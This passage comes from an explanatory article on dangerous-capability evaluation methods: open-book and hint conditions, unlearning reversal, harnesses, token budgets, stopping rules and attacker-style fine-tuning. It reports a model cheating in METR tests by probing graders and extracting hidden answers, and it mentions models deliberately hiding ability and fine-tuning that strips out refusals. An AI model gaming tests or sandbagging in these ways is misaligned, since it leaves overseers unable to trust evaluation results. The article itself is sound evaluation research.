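The test had no condition with an irrelevant text, which leaves some doubt about the circuit-breaking result. The safeguard may have disrupted the model's use of the specific facts in the abstract, or it may have disrupted its answers to any question accompanied by threat-related biology. Testing with an abstract on the same subject that lacked the answer would help distinguish these explanations.

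The team also combined the two attacks, fine-tuning the models on the biology papers and then supplying the abstracts. None of its defences withstood this, not even filtering combined with circuit-breaking. This may be partly because the questions, abstracts and training text all came from the same collection, so the models could have learned about the papers they were tested on. Questions from papers outside the training text would show how much this overlap contributed. But the overlap can't explain everything, because when the prompt already contains the facts, an attacker only needs to undo the circuit-breaking, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia was enough to weaken that.

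### Working through the numbers

Because guessing inflates multiple-choice scores, it helps to correct for it before comparing conditions. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right on a quarter of its guesses, so its score *p* is:

p = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

Solving for *k* gives the corrected score:

k = (p − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

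Here is an invented example, with one model trained on unfiltered text and another on filtered text.

| | Closed-book | Corrected | Open-book | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 60% | 47% | 90% | 87% |
| Filtered model | 27% | 3% | 88% | 84% |

Filtering has removed nearly all the closed-book knowledge but lowered the corrected open-book score by only three points. The supplied text adds 40 points to the unfiltered model's score and 81 to the filtered model's. If the evaluator had reported only the open-book scores, the two models would have looked almost the same.

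Suppose an irrelevant text lowers the unfiltered model's raw score from 60 to 57 per cent. The content of the right passage then adds 33 raw points, rather than the 30 found by comparing scores with and without the passage, because it also offsets the 3 points lost to the added length.

With 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the filtered model's score of 27 per cent runs from about 24 to 30 per cent. That is consistent with guessing, so the corrected score of 3 per cent isn't proof that the model retained any knowledge.

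The correction also assumes that guesses are random. If a model picks the longest answer whenever it doesn't know, and that rule is right 46 per cent of the time, the evaluator should replace 0.25 with 0.46 and 0.75 with 0.54. The unfiltered model's closed-book score then falls from 47 to 26 per cent. The evaluator can make this adjustment only if they know how often such shortcuts give the right answer.

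The filter had little to remove from the real models. After the correction, the unfiltered model's score on the 868 harder questions falls from 43.2 per cent to 24 per cent, and its score with separately scored answers falls from 36.3 per cent to 15 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the model passed 50 per cent on the full test, so it was weak at biology even without filtering. These results don't establish whether filtering would work as well on a much larger model. The protein study cites encouraging experiments in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as models grew, but those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were even smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' model.

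### Hints in tasks with many steps

For a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure, evaluators can replace the open-book condition with a series of hints, from none to most of the solution, because no single passage contains the answer. The hint level at which a model begins to succeed gives a rough idea of which part it can't do alone.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divided 40 tasks from hacking competitions into smaller questions. In unguided mode, the model had to find the hidden flag by itself. In guided mode, it answered the smaller questions in order, and the last one asked for the flag, so the evaluators could compare final answers between the two modes. The smaller questions acted as hints. For example, asking which file contains the account credentials tells the model that such a file exists.

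Only four of the eight models found more flags with guidance; three found fewer, and one found the same number. GPT-4o went from five flags to seven and Llama 3.1 405B from three to six, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to six. Because each model attempted each task only once, a difference of one flag may well be due to chance.

The two modes also had different budgets. Unguided models had up to 15 steps for the whole task, while guided models had five for each smaller question. On a task with five questions, a guided model therefore had 25 steps, ten more than an unguided one, but could use only five of them on the final question. A comparison of runs with and without hints should keep the budget the same, or at least repeat the unguided run with the larger one.

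OpenAI's o1-preview found only 10 per cent of the flags but answered 46.8 per cent of the smaller questions, the highest share of any model. It could apparently do many parts of the tasks but often couldn't put them together. These models are long out of date, so their scores matter mainly for what they show about the method.

An unguided run may contain hints that nobody intended. In a CAISI evaluation, AI agents found the solution to a Cybench task in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. Web search can supply solutions too. Before calling a run unguided, an evaluator has to search the files for the answer and read the logs of what the model opened.

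Newer cyber tests include hints as part of their design. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, at four levels of information. At level 0 the model has only the program's source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the developers' fix.

Researchers disagree about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1, on the grounds that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. But Wang and colleagues point out that attackers routinely study published fixes to attack systems whose owners haven't installed them. To support a claim about those attackers, a test has to give the model the fix. For a claim about finding unknown flaws, even the level 1 description reveals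 too much, because it includes the flaw's type and approximate location.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated company networks. Its web application tests have three levels of information. At the lowest level, the model receives only the application's address. The next level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the highest adds the type of flaw on each page. The best system tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks, and 33.0 per cent when it had more concrete hints. In tasks that began with a foothold inside the network, hints raised its success rate from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent.

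The doubling on web tasks suggests that much of the difficulty was working out where to look. Even with the extra hints, the system failed on two-thirds of those tasks, so it also had trouble exploiting flaws it knew about. Defenders who published a flaw's location before fixing it would have helped this system considerably.

Giving models very little or very much information can make them harder to compare. *BountyBench* (2025) found many ties when models had little or no information, because most of them failed, and notes that scores bunch together again when models have so much information that most succeed. An evaluator who tests several levels of information is more likely to include one at which the models differ.

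Even the lowest level usually includes a lot of help. *ReproBench* (2026) notes that existing cyber benchmarks give the model a target that is already installed and running. Building a copy of the vulnerable system can be a substantial part of real work, so *ReproBench* scores that stage too.

A success after a hint doesn't prove that the hint caused it. CyberGym passes an input if it crashes the old version of a program but not the fixed version. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an input can pass by triggering a different defect from the one in the description. To find out whether the model used the hint, the evaluator can read the log of its work. She can also adapt the irrelevant-text control by giving the model a true but useless hint of the same length. For the loom, she might tell the model what wood the frame is made of.

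### Returning removed knowledge through context

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, a process known as unlearning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this can't stop a capable model from using the knowledge, because a user can put it back through the prompt. They express the idea as an approximate equality:

original model's answer to a question ≈ altered model's answer to the same question with added context

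In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then explain that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

The argument holds even for perfect unlearning, which at best produces a model that never learned about tigers. A user could explain tigers to that model too. Removal could prevent this only if it also took out the underlying concepts, and then the model could no longer reason about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect those filters to be imperfect, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

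*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, and its argument depends on the model having enough related knowledge and reasoning ability to use the explanation. The open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* support part of that argument, because filtered models used biology they had never learned when given abstracts that each contained the answer. These results don't test the stronger claim in *UnUnlearning* that a model can work out an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt.

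Later researchers have largely accepted this problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method that confines chosen knowledge to one part of a model so that developers can delete it. The researchers expect that a model could still use this knowledge if a prompt supplied it, and they recommend the method as one safeguard among several.

For a hosted model, this weakness can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dangerous biology out of the weights and give only trusted researchers access to a database that contains it. This wouldn't work for a model with public weights, because anyone could connect their own documents to it.

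### Whether an open-book test measures reading or skill

An open-book question may test only reading comprehension if the passage contains the answer. Someone who already has the passage could read it without the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues similarly concede that a model with a search tool is likely to offer limited uplift, since a person could use the same tool directly.

This is a good objection to treating a high open-book score as evidence of danger. It is weaker against O'Brien and colleagues, who used the score to test a claim of safety. A developer might argue that a model is safe because its weights lack certain facts. If the model answers well once someone pastes in a public abstract, that argument fails for any user who can find the abstract. Measuring how much harm such a user could then do would take an uplift study.

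The strength of the objection also depends on how hard the questions were, and the descriptions of them conflict. O'Brien and colleagues say they wanted questions a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract. But they instructed Claude to write a challenging, PhD-level open-book test that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If the questions matched those instructions, the filtered models did more than copy answers from the abstracts. Giving some of the questions and abstracts to non-experts would show which description fits.

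A better test of skill gives the model the material it needs but withholds the conclusion. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) comes close to this. Besides WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which mostly test recall, it uses ProtocolQA, a set of 108 laboratory procedures that each contain one planted error. The model sees the whole procedure but has to work out what is wrong and how to fix it. Running such questions with and without a reference text would show whether the text improves the diagnosis.

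In the loom example, the evaluator could give the model the maker's general rule relating tension to thread thickness, then ask about a cloth that the manual doesn't list. A model that gets the setting right has applied the rule, since the prompt didn't contain the answer. The evaluator should also ask the question without the rule, in case the model already knew it.

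## Drawing out ability with prompts, tools and scaffolds

Giving a model a reference text changes the information it has. An evaluator can also change how the model works on the task by rewording the instructions, allowing more reasoning, repeating the attempt or adding software that organises the task. None of this changes the model's weights. These methods can remove obstacles, supply content or give the model more computation, and many do more than one of these. A good control run keeps one effect and leaves out another.

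### What each method adds

Clear instructions mostly remove obstacles. If the evaluator asks for "the setting" of the loom and the model gives the belt speed, asking instead for the number of turns of the tension wheel clears up the misunderstanding. But an instruction can also contain a hint. "Answer with a whole number below ten" fixes the format, but it also makes the correct answer, seven, easier to guess. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can ask again with "answer with a number" and see whether the improvement remains.

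When a prompt includes worked examples, the evaluator has to separate the help they give with format from the help they give with content. Suppose the prompt begins with the settings for five other looms. The evaluator can replace these with five answered questions about typewriters, where each answer is also a single number. If the score improves just as much, the model mainly needed to see the format. If only the loom examples help, they either gave the model new information about looms or helped it use information it already had. To help decide between these explanations, the evaluator can shuffle the answers among the loom examples, which keeps the subject but removes the correct information. This control is imperfect because false examples can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

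A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so asking it to reason step by step gives it more calculation and lets it build on intermediate results. Many models now reason this way without prompting and have a setting for how much effort to spend. To measure the effect, the evaluator keeps the prompt the same and varies the effort setting or the token limit. If her prompt also lists the steps, she should compare it with a plain request to work step by step under the same limit. Extra reasoning can't recover an arbitrary fact that the weights never stored, but it might help the model work out the Halvorsen's setting from a general rule about linen.

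Tools differ in what they add. A web browser supplies content, while a Python interpreter carries out calculations that the model might get wrong. A command line lets the model run its own code and read the error messages. To control for what a browser adds, evaluators can cut the network connection, as AISI did with Zero Energy. For an interpreter, they can let the model write programs but not run them, which shows how much of the gain depends on running them.

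Scaffolds, also known as harnesses, combine several of these methods. In ReAct, a common simple design, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool until it submits an answer. Other scaffolds plan the task, check the work or use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so the model can keep working past its context limit. Compaction removes an obstacle and adds computation by allowing more turns. A scaffold can also supply content if its designers wrote advice about the subject into its prompts. The evaluator should therefore read those prompts, then change one component at a time while keeping the token budget the same.

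Several instances of one model can divide up a task or criticise each other's work. They share the same weights, so they bring in no outside knowledge unless they have different documents or tools. But they use more computation and may catch each other's mistakes. A fair comparison gives a single instance the same total number of tokens. A second comparison has the same number of instances attempt the task separately, to test whether discussion helped.

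### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds at a task 2 per cent of the time will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. The calculation works only if the model's success rate on that particular task is 2 per cent. A model that always solves the same two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others also averages 2 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each task it will still have solved only two. Evaluators need to repeat each task to tell these cases apart.

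A model's failures in an evaluation are weak evidence that a user who can also try many times would fail. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a user making 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that this user's chance was below 5 per cent, the evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

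A success among many failures counts as usable ability only if the user can recognise it. Someone who asks for a computer program can run each version and see which one works. Checking written advice may take as much expertise as the task itself. For example, a check might accept every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If two of 100 attempts are correct, it will accept both, along with about five wrong ones. A user who picks one of the accepted answers at random then has less than a one in three chance of being right.

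*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), an AISI study, tested how much it helps a model to know when its answer is correct. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In one condition the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. The study left out multiple-choice questions, on which a model with feedback could have found the answer by elimination.

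Even the 9.3 points may overstate what a user would gain, because the scoring gave credit if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

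Feedback on correctness also supplies content, though very little per reply. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic for tasks where users can check answers by outside means, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

An evaluator can use the same number of tokens on one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the token budget between ten separate runs raised the average success rate from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did better with one long run. An evaluator who tries only one approach may therefore underestimate some models more than others.

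### Developing on one set of tasks and testing on another

Reusing the development tasks for the final score can inflate it considerably. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task whichever prompt it gets. The best of the 20 prompts will score about 42 per cent by luck alone. If the evaluator then runs that prompt on new tasks of the same difficulty, the score will probably fall back to about 30 per cent.

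AISI's elicitation protocol, a checklist for its researchers, calls for separate sets of tasks for development and testing. Researchers first measure a baseline, the score before they try to improve it. They choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They also check that no information about the test tasks leaks into development, and that the two sets are similar enough for an improvement on one to be informative about the other.

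AISI asks its researchers to report methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the effort. Reporting both helps readers judge how much searching it took to find the best result. AISI's checklist also includes fixing glaring failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI regards the norms for the more intuitive parts of this work as still developing.

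METR (2024) published a similar procedure as an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks autonomously. The evaluator uses development tasks to improve the prompts, scaffold and any fine-tuning, then runs the improved setup on test tasks. METR suggests its public tasks as a starting point for development and its unpublished ones for testing. Someone then reads the record of every run that didn't get full marks, to check that a faulty task, grader or scaffold wasn't the cause. The evaluator also checks that the model does better on easier tasks, since a model that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones may have run into a bug.

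METR's protocol also covers results whose confidence interval includes a danger threshold. The evaluator can rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, correcting for the repeated checks. Otherwise, she treats the model as above the threshold.

A later version of this approach appeared in July 2026 in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members that includes the UK, the US and the European Union. Citing AISI's protocol, it recommends three separate sets of tasks:

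- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set of 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set of 20 to 30 per cent, which the evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

For a benchmark of 100 tasks, this could mean 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. With only 24 tasks, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

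The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final one. Grading should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Evaluators should also compare early results with published scores, because a company hosting the model may run it with a shorter context limit or in a degraded form, and prompting cannot fix that. The guidance mainly concerns automatically graded question sets, though many of its recommendations also apply to agents.

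### How much the harness can matter

ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning by having a model play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and goals for itself. A high score isn't evidence of any dangerous ability. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

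In the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries them through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record gets long, it uses compaction. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
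| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores came from different effort settings. The harnesses' scores differed by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. Effort made a big difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the Adapter, so an evaluator who had used only the Adapter might have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters for this test. More effort didn't always help, because Astra did better in the Standard harness with no effort than with a little.

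The Adapter's advantage most likely came from removing an obstacle in the Standard harness, where the model lost any reasoning it hadn't written down and had to redo some of it. Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage, because the model used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses. ARC Prize also didn't describe the Adapter as giving the model any information about the games.

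ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Adapter to see how well a model does with features its own developer designed. The Adapter score is usually more relevant to a dangerous-capability evaluation if users have those features too. An evaluator can't validly compare one model's score in one harness with another model's score in the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra's 99.9 per cent was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retained reasoning and compaction had a large effect with Sol.

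Other comparisons show smaller or less certain effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general-purpose assistant, using three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one in which the same model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one in which the same model acted as planner, actor and rater. The largest difference between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, while GPT-5.5's scores on those tasks varied by only 6 points.

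The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the difference to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the division into roles. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the two structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The three-role scaffold beat ReAct on those tasks only with Anthropic's models.

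For coding, the choice of harness may affect token use more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a model in a wasteful harness could therefore look incapable when it had only run out of tokens.

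METR (2026) also checked whether its simple scaffolds put models at a disadvantage. It measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026, it found that Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, did not appear to give Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 longer time horizons than METR's default scaffolds did.

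Newer models may depend less on coding harnesses than older ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists reported scores ranging from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, and from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The comparison is only suggestive, because the second range mixes two versions of the model and the scores come from separate reports. Starace's result for Opus 4.7 suggests the opposite.

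### Changing the token budget in a cyber test

Results in cyber evaluations also depend on the test conditions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models much larger inference budgets than usual on their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and used compaction so that the models could make use of them. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

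Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimated time horizons for an 80 per cent chance of success on the same kind of task. For the strongest models at the time, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that tasks that take people longer generally take models more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A simulated attack called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

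The token budget also affects comparisons between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that tracked progress only at the lower budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

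These budgets add computation and give a model time to recover from mistakes. In the longer runs, the model also learns more about the target from its own actions, as a real attacker would. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates exactly. It adds that METR's results suggest the same growth may not occur in all software engineering tasks.

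### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, which makes results easy to compare and limits the cost. A low budget is harmless when the model succeeds anyway. With only 2.5 million tokens, AISI recorded success rates near 100 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its suite of short cyber tests. After that, AISI needed harder tasks more than bigger budgets. But if a model fails at a fixed budget, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the ability or needed more tokens.

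Another rule is to continue until extra effort stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the growth that remains at the end of a test from the last doubling of the budget:

remaining growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40 per cent with 25 million tokens and 43 per cent with 50 million, the remaining growth is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below 1 point weak. All ten models they examined on AISI's short cyber tasks were above that level at 50 million tokens. But the threshold is very low, because with 71 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes among the 355 runs are enough to exceed it.

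Scores can level off for several reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because the attack was apparently too hard for it, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A limit on turns or a poor scaffold can also flatten the curve, and so could a model deliberately hiding its ability. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual token budget, yet letting the models resubmit their answers raised the success rate by about 14 points. Before stopping, the evaluator should therefore try a different kind of elicitation as well as more of the kind already used.

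Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget per attempt grows, this figure first falls, because more attempts succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will never succeed. In an invented example, 100 runs at $5 each produce 2 successes, 100 at $10 produce 10, and 100 at $20 produce 12, so each success costs $250, $100 and about $167 respectively. An attacker who needs only one success and can afford $167 has no reason to stop at $100, so the budget with the lowest cost per success is a poor place to set an upper bound.

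A third rule is to match the resources and skill of the person the evaluation is supposed to represent. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, so 100 attempts would cost around $1,000, which many criminals could afford. A test at that level exceeds what a lone amateur with a free chatbot could do, so a failure is useful evidence that the amateur would fail too. A claim about a well-funded state requires a test with a far larger budget. Skill has to match too, as with Redwood Research's red teams, because a larger token budget won't make up for not knowing how to build a scaffold.

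METR's 2024 protocol for its own tests of autonomous agents sets the token budget at no less than twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. Under the protocol, evaluators haven't finished elicitation if another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance on the test tasks. They also adjust the final score for improvements that might come after the test.

These rules work best together. If the assumed attacker has a clear limit, the evaluator can stop once the test has gone well beyond it. Otherwise, she should continue until several methods have stopped producing gains. If the money runs out before either happens, the result is a lower bound that was still rising, and she has to report the budget at which she stopped.

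### When a high score comes from cheating

More elicitation also gives a model more chances to find a way around the task. If it has a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the grading software on each attempt, it has an 87 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts. An automatic grader may count an attempt that exploits the flaw as a success.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold, where METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

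| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is the first treatment, which counts cheating runs as failures. This can underestimate the model, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those runs out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

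Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes a different skill from the one these tasks were supposed to measure, though an evaluator interested in hacking might want to investigate such exploits. A 270-hour estimate based on them would be poor evidence of whether Sol could complete a long software project. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

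METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. An instruction to get the highest possible score might therefore increase both honest successes and cheating. The best remedy is to fix the faulty tasks and run them again, so that the model can succeed only by doing the work. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can at least read the successful runs as carefully as the failed ones and report the score under each treatment of cheating, as METR did.

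## Fine-tuning the model to estimate a worst case

An evaluator who improves only the prompts, tools and token budget is still testing the model as released, and someone who downloads the weights may achieve much more by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of other recent open-weight models had tested only the released versions, estimating harm from how often they refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues, working at OpenAI, instead trained the model as an attacker might and then tested the result.

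### Removing refusals and raising skill

An attacker might train a model to stop refusing, or to get better at the dangerous task. In the loom example, the attacker could stop refusals by training the model not to object to questions about machinery, and could improve its skill with an hour of questions about old looms. An evaluator should run the two kinds of training separately to measure the effect of each.

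The first kind produces a helpful-only model. Developers can make one by leaving out the training that teaches a model to refuse, or by training a finished model to comply.

Discarding refusals and scoring only the remaining answers can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 20 right. It scores 15 per cent if refusals count as failures and 75 per cent if they are discarded. The evaluator then trains the model to comply, and it gets 55 of the 100 right. The 15 per cent was too low, and the 75 per cent was too high because the model had mostly refused the harder questions. If training in the subject then raises the score to 65 per cent, the extra ten points could reflect new skill or existing skill that this training brought out, and further tests are needed to tell which.

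The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes capability as the upper limit of the threat, and disposition as what the model will do within that limit. Access to the weights makes it possible to change the disposition, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or motive, so the concern is mainly about highly motivated attackers.

### Choosing the training

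An evaluator can train the model with demonstrations or reinforcement learning. Demonstrations are examples of good answers, and training on them makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Demonstrations must come from a person or another model that can already do the task. Reinforcement learning requires a reliable grader and a model that succeeds at least occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

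Removing refusals usually takes much less data than raising skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Good training material for a specialist skill is scarcer, and experts may have to select it. The evaluator should record scores during training so that she can report whether they were still rising when it stopped.

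As with prompts, the evaluator has to keep the final test tasks out of training, and needs a separate set of tasks to decide when to stop training.

She should also test the model's general ability before and after training. Heavy training on a narrow subject can damage a model's fluency or reasoning, and a low score on the dangerous tasks may then reflect that damage. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against harmful training, measures harmfulness separately from coherence and usefulness, and doesn't count an attack as successful if the model produces harmful content but has lost its coherence or usefulness. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared set of attacks, defences and tests, also scores both harmfulness and remaining general ability.

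### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in this way before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team stood in for the attacker by training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods.

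The first kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. The second kind aimed to raise the model's skill in biology or cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while reasoning, because it had found earlier that browsing improved biology scores considerably. OpenAI also trained the model on specialist material, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts.

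The team compared the trained model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. In four further tests with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

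The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than the open-weight models in the comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, though often only slightly. On SecureBio's tests it was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. But the other open models weren't fine-tuned this way, so their scores may understate their worst cases. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say they couldn't train every model. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

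#### A score of zero from a model that could do the work

One of the biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A reader who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had no knowledge of the subject.

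METR (2025), which reviewed the study's method, asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after training and to say which failures came from refusal and which from lack of capability. In response, OpenAI included results for a version with only the anti-refusal training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and browsing.

That leaves less room for gains from specialist training, but the study doesn't show that such gains are always small. The model had been through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment. The team added only limited data and didn't try restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. A comparison with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology text, gave no sign that the reduction had hurt gpt-oss's performance. Wallace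 and colleagues took this as a hint that restoring the text would bring no quick gain, but they still list restoring it as something that might raise scores.

#### More attempts and majority voting

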